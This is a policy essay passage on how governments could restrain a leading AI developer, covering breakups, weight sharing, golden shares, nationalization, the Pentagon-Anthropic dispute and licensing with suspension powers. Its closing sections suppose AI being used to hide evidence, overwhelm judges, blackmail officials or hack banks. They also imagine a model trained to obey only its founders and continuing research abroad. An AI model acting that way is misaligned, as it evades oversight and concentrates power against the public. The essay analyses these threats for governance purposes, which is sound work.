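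The research staff are harder to divide, because a court can assign a laboratory to a company but cannot make the scientists stay there. If most of the best researchers joined the same successor, the other might soon be a weak competitor with an old model. California, where the leading developers have their headquarters, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A decree could bar the successors from hiring each other's employees for a few years, but those employees could still leave for a third company.

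Researchers don't write down much of what they know about which experiments are worth trying. The Bell breakup raised the same problem on a smaller scale. Bell Laboratories stayed with AT&T, and the seven regional companies set up a shared laboratory, staffed partly from Bell. That took time, but the regional companies mainly needed to run networks that already worked, whereas a successor to an AI developer would have to invent something new within months.

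This obstacle would shrink if AI did most of the research. If Firm A's best model designed the next one, a copy of that model would contain much of the firm's know-how, and each successor company could use a copy immediately. Compute would then matter more than staff, and a breakup might be easier to carry out than it is in December 2026.

A breakup would turn one leader into two, each of which could check the other, but outside competitors would still be far behind. The court would need to prevent the founders from controlling both companies, a problem the Standard Oil decree did not solve. There is also little precedent for dividing a company into competitors that do the same thing. The largest example is probably the German chemical group IG Farben, which the Allies broke up after World War II because of its part in the war economy. The economist Felix Poege found that patenting rose strongly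 in the fields where the breakup reduced concentration. But the Allies had occupied Germany, so they did not have to persuade the company or defeat it in court.

### Copying the weights to competitors

Instead of breaking up the leading firm, a court could order it to give its model weights to several rivals, much as AT&T had to license its patents for free in 1956. The transfer could take days once the order was final, and it would help firms that already had chips, staff and customers. It would also narrow the gap between the leader and other firms more than a breakup would.

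But a copy goes out of date, so the order would also have to cover future models, which would weaken the leader's incentive to build them. The 1956 decree avoided this problem by letting AT&T charge royalties on later patents. The Bell study also suggests that free technology is not enough for competitors who lack access to something else they need, which in AI would most likely be compute.

The more serious objection is security. Patents are already public, but leaked weights can help criminals or hostile governments, and nobody can recall them. Suppose each company holding a copy has an independent 5% chance of having it stolen in a given year. Dividing the company in two raises the chance of at least one theft from 5% to almost 10%, and giving copies to four competitors instead raises it to about 23%. The real figures could be lower if the court allowed only companies with excellent security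 to receive the weights, but few competitors might qualify.

An order could require the leader to let competitors use the model on the leader's servers, which would keep the weights in one place. But the leader could watch what its rivals did with the model, and the order would be as hard to enforce as any other equal-access rule. Dividing the company looks better than copying its weights to many rivals if the model is dangerous, while copying looks better if the model is safe and the main worry is a monopoly. Military agencies that relied on the model might well oppose both, as the Defense Department opposed the case against AT&T.

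## Whether state ownership spreads control or moves it to the government

A court-ordered breakup leaves every part of a company privately owned. Supporters of public ownership argue that it would give voters a say, through their government, in what the company does. Critics reply that a government already has an army and a police force, so giving it the leading AI developer would replace one controller with a more powerful one. Governments have taken over companies, or bought a say in them, often enough to test both claims.

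### British golden shares

The golden shares that Britain kept in its privatized companies usually had a face value of £1. According to Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament, the shares' usual powers included a limit on how much of the company any one investor could own. The limit was often 15%.

Ministers rarely used these powers. Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), a study for the European Commission, reports only one case in which they stopped a takeover outright by threatening a veto. In May 1996 the government announced it would keep its golden shares in the electricity generators. The Irish Times' *Lang defends decisions on power* explains that this blocked an American company's plan to buy National Power.

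Ministers used their veto over Britoil, a North Sea oil producer, to bargain with BP. In December 1987 the Treasury said it would use its golden share to stop any bidder from gaining control of Britoil's board, according to NZPA-Reuter's *B.P. bid rejected*. BP bought most of the shares anyway. Two months later the chancellor, Nigel Lawson, told the House of Commons that he would not use the veto as long as BP kept promises to manage its British oil fields from Glasgow and to raise North Sea exploration spending from about £200 million a year to at least £300 million by 1990 (Hansard, 1988). The opposition's John Smith called the deal a "pathetic exercise in window dressing", because ministers had presented the share as a protection for Britoil's independence.

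In 1990 a minister told Parliament that BP had complied (Hansard 1990), although McGregor reports that a committee of MPs judged the company more harshly. Ministers therefore had to defend their decision in public, which is part of what supporters of public ownership want. But Parliament had no practical way to make them use the veto.

Counting vetoes understates their effect, because bidders avoid companies they don't expect to be allowed to buy. The golden shares in 12 regional electricity companies expired in 1995. Oxera found that within two years all but one of those companies had merged or had a new owner.

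Managers, not the government, continued to run the companies in which Britain held golden shares. The ownership limits protected those managers because nobody could buy the company and dismiss them. A similar limit at an AI developer could leave its founders even more secure.

### Why the European court objected

EU law protects the free movement of capital, and the European Court of Justice held that a government's special rights in a company, known as golden shares, can deter investors even if the government never uses them. The court delivered 18 rulings on golden shares between 2000 and 2013, and only two arrangements survived, according to *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute.

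In May 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against Britain's golden share in BAA, which owned Heathrow and other airports. The share let ministers block the sale of an airport, and the company's articles stopped any investor from holding more than 15% of the votes. Britain argued that both restrictions were matters of private company law, and chose not to defend them as necessary in the public interest (European Court of Justice's *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003)). It gave up the BAA share in October 2003 and several other golden shares in May 2004, according to Oxera (2018).

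In a Spanish case the same day, the court said that a system of government approval is lawful only if officials apply objective criteria that companies know in advance, and anyone affected can challenge the decision. Spain's system failed because the law gave officials very broad discretion. Britain's might well have failed too, because a minister had told Parliament in 1995 that it was "not possible to define in advance the circumstances" in which the government would use its golden shares (Hansard (1995)).

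The European Court of Justice upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies in 2002. The Belgian government could object only to certain decisions about strategic assets, only after the company had made them, and only within strict time limits, and national courts could review its objections. These limits are a good way to restrain the official who holds the share, but AI would need an exception to the rule that objections come after the decision, because an objection would be too late if the developer had already copied its weights abroad.

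A 1960 German law limited each Volkswagen shareholder to 20% of the votes and required an 80% majority for resolutions that normally need 75%. The state of Lower Saxony owned about 20% of the company, so it could block those resolutions alone. Lower Saxony and the federal government could also each appoint two members of the supervisory board for as long as they held any shares. In 2007 the European Court of Justice ruled against the law because it gave public shareholders more influence than their investment would normally give them, and because Germany had not shown why workers or small shareholders needed this protection (*The Volkswagen Law restricts the free movement of capital* (2007)). Germany dropped the voting limit and the appointment rights but kept the 80% rule. In 2013 the court accepted that Germany had complied with its ruling, as Agence Europe's *Commission loses Volkswagen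 Law case* (2013) reported.

The court was protecting investors rather than citizens, and governments often kept their influence by other means. ECGI notes that France gave up its golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine but could still screen foreign investment in energy.

### China's 1% stakes

China's "special management shares" are tiny, but some carry a great deal of control. In April 2021 three state bodies, one of them a fund connected to the internet regulator, paid about €275,000 for 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese unit. At that price the whole unit would have been worth about €27 million, so this was plainly not an ordinary investment. The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023) describes the rights that came with the stake:

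- The state investors could nominate one of the unit's three directors. They chose Wu Shugang, a Communist Party official.
- Wu had a vote on strategy, mergers, the use of profits and the choice of the top three executives.
- The unit could not appoint or dismiss its editor in chief, who acts as chief censor, without Wu's approval.
- Wu could chair a content safety committee or choose its chair.

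The other two directors could outvote Wu on some business questions but not on the choice of censor. The unit holds licenses for the news app Toutiao and for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. A person told Yang and Goh (2021) that the stake did not extend to TikTok or to ByteDance's parent company. State investors have taken similar stakes in other companies, and Weibo's annual report for 2025 still lists a 1% state holding in one of its main units.

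Critics of public stakes are right that the size of a stake can be a poor guide to the power that comes with it. In China, though, the state's shares in companies may not have created that power. Officials could already fine these companies or withdraw their licenses, and courts were unlikely to stop them. The shares mainly gave officials a routine way to use influence they already had.

The officials' choice of rights is still worrying for AI. They accepted a minority of votes on business matters but insisted on control over what people could read and watch. A government with the same rights over a popular chatbot could influence the answers that hundreds of millions of people receive.

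### Seizures and rescues in the United States

American governments have gone further and taken control of whole companies, usually in a war or a financial crisis.

| Companies and start of control | Legal basis | What officials decided | End of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, December 1917 | Army funding law of 1916, then the Federal Control Act of 1918 | Services, rates, wages and new equipment | March 1920, after 26 months |
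| Telephones and telegraphs, August 1918 | Joint resolution of Congress | Rates and wages | July 1919, after 12 months |
| AIG, September 2008 | Emergency lending power in the Federal Reserve Act | New chief executive, full payment of AIG's trading partners | December 2012, after 4.3 years |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, September 2008 | Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008 | New chief executives, nearly all profits to the Treasury from 2013 | Still under government control at the end of 2025 |
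| General Motors, July 2009 | Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008 | New chief executive and most of the board, bankruptcy | December 2013, after 4.4 years |

President Wilson seized the railroads because they could not move wartime traffic efficiently while competing with each other. The government cut inessential passenger services and ordered more than 100,000 cars and 1,930 engines built to standard designs, according to *U.S. government takes over control of nation's railroads*. The 1918 act suspended antitrust law and promised the owners their average operating income from the three years before the United States fully mobilized. It required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty (Financial History (2024)).

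The National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* explains that Congress had to pass another law to return the railroads because the Senate never ratified the peace treaty. William McAdoo, who ran the railroads for Wilson, had proposed five more years of federal control, and the railroad unions wanted permanent public ownership, but Congress refused both. However, the *Transportation Act of 1920* preserved the president's power to seize railroads in a later war, and Truman used that power in 1950.

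Under federal control, the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, ran the telephones. He had long wanted the Post Office to own them, and he raised long-distance rates. In April 1919 thousands of telephone operators in New England went on strike and won higher wages within a week. Congress ended federal control that summer. Voters and workers therefore had some influence, though mostly over when federal control ended.

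The 2008 rescues gave the government shares as well as control. It took about 80% of AIG, an insurer, and 61% of General Motors. The Obama administration said it did not want to run General Motors and mostly left daily decisions to managers. But members of Congress pressed the company to keep dealerships open, and Congress passed a law giving closed dealers a right to arbitration. By the time the Treasury sold its last General Motors shares, it had lost more than $10 billion on the company's rescue.

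Hult describes the stakes the US government has taken in companies during financial crises as temporary. This is true of AIG and General Motors, but not of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders. The Treasury put about $191 billion into the two companies and had received about $300 billion from them by 2019. The law set no date for releasing them from government control, and a government has little reason to release companies quickly while it collects their profits.

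### R Street's case against government equity

R Street argues that government ownership of transformative technology companies "reliably produces stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline". Its evidence comes mainly from three European companies.

State ownership alone can't explain why Germany was slow to adopt broadband. R Street blames the state's remaining stake in Deutsche Telekom after the company's privatization in 1996, and contrasts Germany with Scandinavia, where progress was faster. But Oxera notes that the Swedish and Finnish governments each owned more than half of their countries' main telephone companies, Telia and Sonera, when the two agreed to merge.

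R Street concedes that Airbus had mixed results. When the A380 airliner ran more than two years late, the French and German leaders argued over which country would lose jobs. But Airbus has delivered more airliners than Boeing every year since 2019. The French, German and Spanish governments still own about a quarter of the company, although they gave up most of their special rights over its management in 2013. Those rights may have done more harm than the governments' shareholdings.

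In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in Renault from 15% to almost 20%. It then blocked a resolution that would have kept the rule of one vote per share, so that a new law could double the votes of long-term shareholders, including the government. This is R Street's best example, because a government with a passive 5% stake in an AI company could also buy more shares or change the voting rules. However, it is evidence that state ownership can bring political control, not that it causes stagnation.

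All three examples are companies in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often state ownership fails. Oxera more carefully compared six companies in which governments held special rights with similar companies elsewhere. Some of the six did worse and others did better, and the overall result was inconclusive. Larger studies that Oxera reviewed found that companies usually perform better after privatization, and one found that golden shares reduced long-term share prices. Government influence probably does worsen company performance on average, but not reliably.

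TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is the best counterexample to the claim that state ownership moves control to the government. Taiwan's government provided nearly half of its initial capital in 1987 and still owns about 6%. TSMC had experienced managers and foreign customers who could go elsewhere, which probably mattered more for its independence than who owned the shares. The customers of an AI developer with a decisive lead could not leave, so TSMC's example is less reassuring for such a developer.

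Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. It invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any company. The finance ministry sets its rules, and the central bank chooses the investments. These limits keep politicians from running companies, but they would also prevent the fund from restraining an AI company. Norway's model is a good way to share profits without moving control to the government, but it would leave an AI company's founders in charge.

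The Norwegian rules also depend on politics. In November 2025 parliament suspended the system for excluding companies on ethical grounds, partly because the government feared that the fund might have to sell its shares in large American technology companies.

R Street's stronger argument is that people increasingly rely on AI to form their beliefs, so a government that can influence a model may influence public opinion. The rights Chinese officials obtained at ByteDance support this concern much better than anything that happened at Deutsche Telekom.

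### Safeguards against a determined executive

Independent commissions have been hard to keep independent of the president in the United States. Congress gave the director of the agency that controls Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac a five-year term and protection against dismissal without cause. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held this protection unconstitutional, and President Biden replaced the director the same day. In 2025 a later director, Bill Pulte, became chairman of both companies' boards. He also referred several of President Trump's opponents to the Justice Department for alleged mortgage fraud. Critics called this political targeting, while Pulte said the agency would pursue fraud by anyone.

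A fixed term without protection against dismissal is weaker still. Directors of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, serve staggered five-year terms. In August 2020 Trump dismissed the chairman and another director over a plan to outsource technology jobs, and the company dropped the plan within days. Many people would approve of that result, but a president could use the same method for worse purposes. The commission in Sanders's bill might do slightly better in court than a single director, because it has several members.

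Spreading votes among governments has worked better. France and Germany could not ignore each other at Airbus, and Lower Saxony's 20% stake helped stop Porsche from taking full control of Volkswagen in 2008 and 2009. The political bargaining that R Street criticizes can also be seen as one government checking another. It slows decisions and often protects local jobs at the company's expense. It also requires governments that are independent of one another, as at Intelsat, so dividing votes among several agencies under one president would not provide the same check.

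Courts have been most useful when the executive acted without the legislature's permission, as in the steel seizure case. When Congress had authorized a seizure, judges mostly deferred. In a 1919 case about telephone rates, the Supreme Court refused to consider whether President Wilson had misused his power to take over the network. Owners can also go uncompensated. In 2015 a judge found that the government had illegally demanded shares in AIG but awarded the shareholders nothing, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the government's rescue. An appeals court later held that the shareholders had no right to bring the claim.

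The European court had an advantage over these American courts because it was outside the governments it judged. Britain gave up its BAA share five months after losing the case. But Britain cared fairly little about the share, and a government would probably fight much harder to keep control of transformative AI.

The strongest safeguard in the American cases was a legislature that wanted the company returned, helped by a law that treated government control as temporary. Such a law does not guarantee that control will end, as the missing peace treaty showed. A better version would end control on a fixed date unless Congress voted to extend it, so that the executive could not keep the company because nobody acted.

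### A technology that strengthens its owner

None of the American takeovers gave the government a tool for staying in power. Running the railroads did not help Wilson win elections or resist Congress, and the government still needed about two million railroad workers. The telephone operators could force Burleson to negotiate because the network stopped working without them. If AI replaced such workers, they could no longer check the government in this way.

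Nuclear technology is a closer comparison. The US government eventually let private companies own reactors but kept its domestic monopoly on nuclear weapons. Governments may be willing to return the commercial part of a technology to private companies while keeping whatever adds to their own power, but in a general-purpose model both parts could be the same set of weights.

The Chinese state's stakes involve a technology that directly helps a government influence its citizens, and its 1% holding at Weibo has lasted for years. But China's government was already authoritarian, so these stakes do not show that a similar one would make a democracy less free. AI might also help legislators, auditors and journalists watch the executive, and no earlier takeover shows whether it would.

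The return of the railroads and General Motors to private ownership is weak evidence that a government would give up transformative AI. A deadline for returning the system would do little to constrain an executive that could use it to ignore Congress and the courts. Someone outside the executive would also need a practical way to stop the system from running, such as holding some of the keys needed to decrypt its weights.

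## Which instruments could bind a firm that is already far ahead

Like keys held outside the executive to restrain the government, most ways of restraining a company would have to be in place before they were needed. Suppose Firm A, the American developer from the earlier examples, has unreleased models a year ahead of anyone else's. It sells an older model and uses the best one only for its own research. It would rather not share, slow down or let inspectors in.

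The table applies each instrument to Firm A. In the rows marked "in advance", Congress or the company is assumed to have acted before Firm A gained its lead.

| Instrument | What sets it off | Who enforces it | How long it takes | What it reaches | If Firm A refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust suit | Exclusionary conduct, which Firm A has avoided | Antitrust agencies and courts | 3.6 years or more in past cases | Assets and access | The claim probably fails first |
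| Price control or equal access | Sales to the public | A regulator | Often most of a year | The older model only | Fines |
| License to train (in advance) | A training run above a set size | A regulator | Days to suspend, months to inspect | Decisions | The regulator orders the data center to stop |
| Windfall clause (in advance) | Enormous profits | The recipient, in court | Years, starting after the profits arrive | Profits | A lawsuit against a much richer defendant |
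| Golden share (in advance) | A decision on its list | The holder, then a court | Days, if the holder knows | Listed decisions | Void contracts and contempt of court |
| Sanders's 50% stake | $200 million a year in AI receipts | The Treasury and a commission | Probably years of litigation | Profits and half the board | The government's claim rises to 60% |
| Defense Production Act order | A presidential order | The executive branch | Days, unless a judge pauses it | Compute, perhaps services | Prosecution or an untested lawsuit |
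| Nationalization by statute | An act of Congress | The executive branch | Almost a year in 1946 | Assets | Marshals take the data centers, but staff may leave |
| International joint venture | A treaty and an act of Congress | Mainly Washington | Two years for Intelsat | Weights and future training | Washington has to enforce the training ban |

Only four of these instruments could change within months what Firm A does with its best model: the license, the golden share, the Defense Production Act and, if Congress acted quickly, nationalization.

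The license looks strongest because the regulator would not have to prove wrongdoing and could send a suspension order to the data center's operator as well as to Firm A. A golden share would do nearly as much, but only if the list of decisions its holder can veto covered internal use and the holder could inspect the company. The government could also reassign computing under a little-used power in the Defense Production Act, which would require no new law as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. Nationalization has the widest reach, but officials would then have to run the laboratory.

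The other instruments in the table also fail. Some depend on an antitrust offense, a price or a profit, but Firm A has committed no antitrust offense, charges nothing for its best model and may report no profit. With half the seats on Firm A's board, the government could deadlock a decision that needs a vote, but it could not stop the research this way. The joint venture would depend on the United States using one of the other powers.

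### Unseen, too slow or impossible to enforce

An instrument can fail because nobody outside Firm A knows about the lead. A president does not issue emergency orders about a model that officials have never heard of, and Firm A's public products don't reveal the lead. The best remedy is information from a source other than the firm. Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to a possible way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards before the government had Anthropic restrict the model in mid-2026. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud providers may become something like regulators of AI. This would help less with a developer that owns its data centers, as Google does.

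Officials may know about the lead and still act too slowly. If Firm A progresses twice as fast as its nearest rival, its lead grows by a month every month. A 12-month lead would grow to 21 months during a nine-month process, and to about 55 months during a lawsuit as long as the one over Google's advertising business. If Firm A were only 1.4 times as fast, its lead would still reach about 29 months by the end of the lawsuit. The government's ability to suspend the research during the proceedings therefore matters most.

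Even a prompt order may have no effect. If Firm A has already sent copies of the weights abroad, seizing its American servers leaves the copies running. Shutting Firm A down might also disable a hospital system or a military network.

Before choosing an instrument, a government would need to know whether the problem is a hidden lead or an unenforceable order. More disclosure could help only with the first, and more marshals only with the second.

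### What Firm A still needs from other people

Firm A cannot make its own advanced chips, but cutting off new ones would hurt it slowly, because those it already has would keep running. Cutting off its electricity would work faster. A large data center cannot move, and a grid operator can disconnect it in minutes, although some developers now have gas turbines on site. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard that draws on a few years of technical work at such a lab, estimates that a government could put existing computing capacity to another use within weeks, while redirecting chip orders would take months or years.

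Firm A's need for money is another weakness. Frontier developers have signed contracts for computing worth tens of billions of dollars, assuming that investors will keep funding them. A court that froze Firm A's bank accounts could stop it from paying salaries and power bills. Firm A also needs the courts to sue suppliers that fail to deliver or employees who leave with its secrets.

Customers and staff also give Firm A reasons to act responsibly. Sales of the older model pay for research, and large customers can leave. Employees can resign, join a competitor, talk to journalists or refuse an instruction.

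Better AI would probably reduce Firm A's dependence on staff first, because models could take over programming and running experiments, and later perhaps choosing which experiments to run. Its dependence on customers and investors might weaken next if it could earn money directly, for instance by designing drugs or trading shares, though it would still need a bank to hold the proceeds. Its need for chips and power should last longest. More efficient software would let it do more with the chips it had, but a new chip factory takes years to build, no matter how capable its designer is.

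A government that wanted lasting control over Firm A would do better to rely on its power over the firm's data centers than on the firm's engineers acting on conscience.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The closest real test of a state's power over a frontier developer began as a contract dispute. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, as Judge Rita Lin recounts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

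On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and exclude it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

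Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In March, Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic from Pentagon systems under two procurement laws. He did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

The ban on contractors was by far the most dangerous of these measures for Anthropic, which rents computing power from Amazon and Google. Both companies work for the military. If the ban had held, they might have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and Anthropic could have lost the data centers where it trains its models.

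Anthropic sued on March 9, and within three weeks Lin suspended the measures before her court. She made the relief permanent on August 27, ruling that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a hearing, and that Hegseth had no authority to impose the contractor ban. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) objected that a supplier of critical military technology should not keep control over the technology's lawful uses.

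A different court, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's exclusion under the other procurement law. In April it declined to suspend the exclusion, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on September 25.

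The majority read the law as covering any supplier able to manipulate a product so that it stops working, regardless of motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deliberate sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms, and warned that the next supplier would have to obey the secretary or risk the same label.

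On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling lets the Pentagon punish American companies for refusing its demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panels that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

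So far Anthropic has kept its two restrictions, and the Pentagon can still buy from other companies. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the label cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but the company did not give in. Firm A cares less about sales, so it would have even less reason to yield to the same pressure.

The comparison with Firm A is imperfect because Firm A would be harder to replace. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and OpenAI soon signed an agreement. If Firm A were a year ahead, no other vendor could offer the government anything as good, so officials would be more tempted to compel the company to serve them. The dispute with Anthropic did not test whether the Defense Production Act would let them do so.

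The measure that threatened Anthropic's access to computing was the one with no legal basis. A legislature that wanted to restrict Firm A through its suppliers would have to authorize this explicitly and specify what hearing the firm gets beforehand.

### What the government would acquire

jhallard sets aside the legal questions, assumes that a determined government gets its way, and asks what it would then own. Because so much of a laboratory's knowledge is unwritten, a few people can make the difference between a leading model and a mediocre one, and many of them are rich enough to leave.

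In jhallard's imagined escalation, the government first obtains a company's existing model, which competitors overtake within months. It then demands the newest model and finds that it refuses some military requests, as its developer trained it to. Under pressure, the company retrains the model, but the work takes twice as long as usual. Senior researchers resign, investors panic, and the government rescues the company in return for board seats. The government ends up controlling a laboratory that is no longer at the frontier.

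This argument is a good warning to a government that wants the best AI for itself. It is a weaker objection if the aim is to stop one company from having sole control, since a seizure that slowed Firm A down would partly achieve that. The argument also depends on Firm A having close competitors. If nobody else were within a year of Firm A, a copy of its best model would remain the most capable in the world for some time after the researchers left.

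jhallard concedes that automation could reverse the argument. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers may fall apart under pressure. One that depends on 15 executives and a largely automated research department would look more like an ordinary defense contractor, which the government knows how to manage. jhallard even suggests that a patient government could simply wait for this to happen.

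Waiting would be risky with Firm A, because automation makes the company easier to take over but also lets its lead grow faster. A company that can train a model to refuse certain requests could also train it to refuse anyone except its founders. Officials who seized the weights would need time to check whom the model obeyed before relying on it.

### A government that needs the firm

A government may have all the necessary powers and choose not to use them. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal exclusion, a senior Pentagon official emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. The government also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Officials wanted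 Anthropic's products even though they had close competitors, so they would find it harder still to punish a firm whose product had none.

Having a copy would give the government some protection. Lin found that Anthropic could not alter, watch or shut down the models it had already delivered to the Pentagon, so a company in that position could not disable them during a dispute. But the copy would not improve, and the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could not go on using systems "trapped in amber". Firm A could therefore put pressure on the government just by withholding the next version.

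Economic dependence might have the same effect. jhallard expects the government to rescue a failing frontier developer because so many of the largest American companies have invested in it or sold it computing power. Firm A could also offer a president a personal benefit, such as early access to its best model before an election.

One remedy is to spread the power to act among officials who do not all depend on the same company. State attorneys general already supervise OpenAI's commitments, and European regulators can fine an American company that sells in Europe. Neither could stop an uncooperative firm from training in an American data center it controls. Congress could give an independent regulator the power to halt such training and let a court order the regulator to do its job. Congress could also forbid agencies from relying on one developer for critical systems, but that rule would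 be hard to follow once the alternatives were a year behind.

### Promises and statutes

Windfall clauses and golden shares usually need the leading firm's consent, which it has little reason to give once it is ahead. Antitrust suits, emergency orders and seizures do not require consent, but they are slower or less certain.

A law that Congress passes after a company has pulled ahead can override the company's earlier contracts. OpenAI said that its agreement with the Pentagon locked in the current rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons, even if the government later changed them. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that the published wording does not lock in those rules, because "lawful" means lawful at the time of use. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favorable accounting rules to banks that took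 over failing competitors, and Congress then abolished those rules. The Supreme Court accepted that the new law applied, though the government could owe the banks damages.

A generous deal with a friendly administration therefore could not give Firm A permanent immunity. At most, it could require a later Congress to compensate the firm for changing the rules.

Firm A could also benefit from the same principle. Howard and Versweyveld cite *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), in which a railroad had given an injured couple free travel for life. Congress banned free passes 35 years later, and the Supreme Court let the railroad stop honoring its promise. With enough influence in Congress, Firm A might obtain a law that made its windfall clause unenforceable.

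A statute passed in advance is the better foundation because Firm A cannot renegotiate it in private. Firm A could still spend heavily on lobbying Congress to repeal it, but repeal requires a public vote.

### Reporting duties with a veto behind them

Combining instruments makes most sense when each covers a different failure. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that independent experts test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. They would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed, and developers would have to report safety incidents promptly.

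The tests for automated research are the most useful part for dealing with Firm A because they could reveal its lead. The veto would have to cover release to customers and heavy internal use, especially using the model to design its successor.

A stronger version would have three parts:

- Cloud providers, chip suppliers and power companies report very large concentrations of computing to a regulator, so that discovery does not depend on Firm A's honesty.
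- The largest training runs, and the use of models to automate AI research, stop after 30 days unless inspectors have cleared them.
- The suspension stays in force during any appeal, and the regulator can order the data center's owner and its electricity supplier to carry it out.

Firm A gains from every postponement in an ordinary lawsuit, but under the second rule it would lose research time until it let the inspectors in. If its lead had been growing by a month every month, the lead would be about 13 months when the suspension began, instead of 55 at the end of a long trial. The lead might keep growing slowly during the suspension, because Firm A could still do some research with smaller experiments.

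A president with such a veto could demand favors from any developer in return for letting its research continue. Henderson feared the Pentagon could use its label in a similar way. Amodei would limit the power to the four named risks and add safeguards against political favoritism, both of which are sensible. A bipartisan panel, published reasons and a court required to rule within weeks would also help, although judges would still tend to defer to national security claims.

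Some combinations of instruments are not worth having. Adding a windfall clause to price control gives the public two claims on profits that Firm A might not report. A golden share plus a 50% stake would give the government a veto but also a reason to want the company to win.

### Whether any law could hold the firm

A pessimist can argue that none of these instruments would bind a firm with a decisive lead. A court order works only if somebody notices a violation, a lawyer files a case, a judge rules, and a bank or a marshal carries out the ruling. A company with far better AI than anyone else would need only one of these steps to fail. It might hide the evidence, overwhelm the judge with arguments that no human could check in time, blackmail an official, or break into the bank's computers. Amodei warns that AI could allow a "surprise seizure of power", quickly or in secret, by people who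 avoid democratic oversight altogether.

The best argument that the law could still bind such a firm is that a company acts through people, and courts can reach people. Firm A needs people to sign its contracts, pay its electricity bills and hold the passwords to its servers. Most of them live and own homes in the United States. A judge can fine them or jail them for contempt, and few engineers would accept jail to protect a founder's control of the company. If one enforcer fails, another agency, a state or a different judge can step in.

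The reply is convincing for a one-year lead starting from the AI of December 2026, because Firm A would have no way to stop marshals from entering a building. Its refusal would be a problem mainly because officials might not know about the lead, might lack a law that fits it, or might prefer to keep using the model.

The reply becomes weaker as the firm depends on fewer people. If a handful of founders could run Firm A with no other staff, they could all move abroad, and the model might continue its research on their instructions. The threat of jail that a judge can use against an executive would not deter the model. The government would then have to disconnect the computers, and an order to the cloud provider or the power company might be more effective than any order to Firm A.
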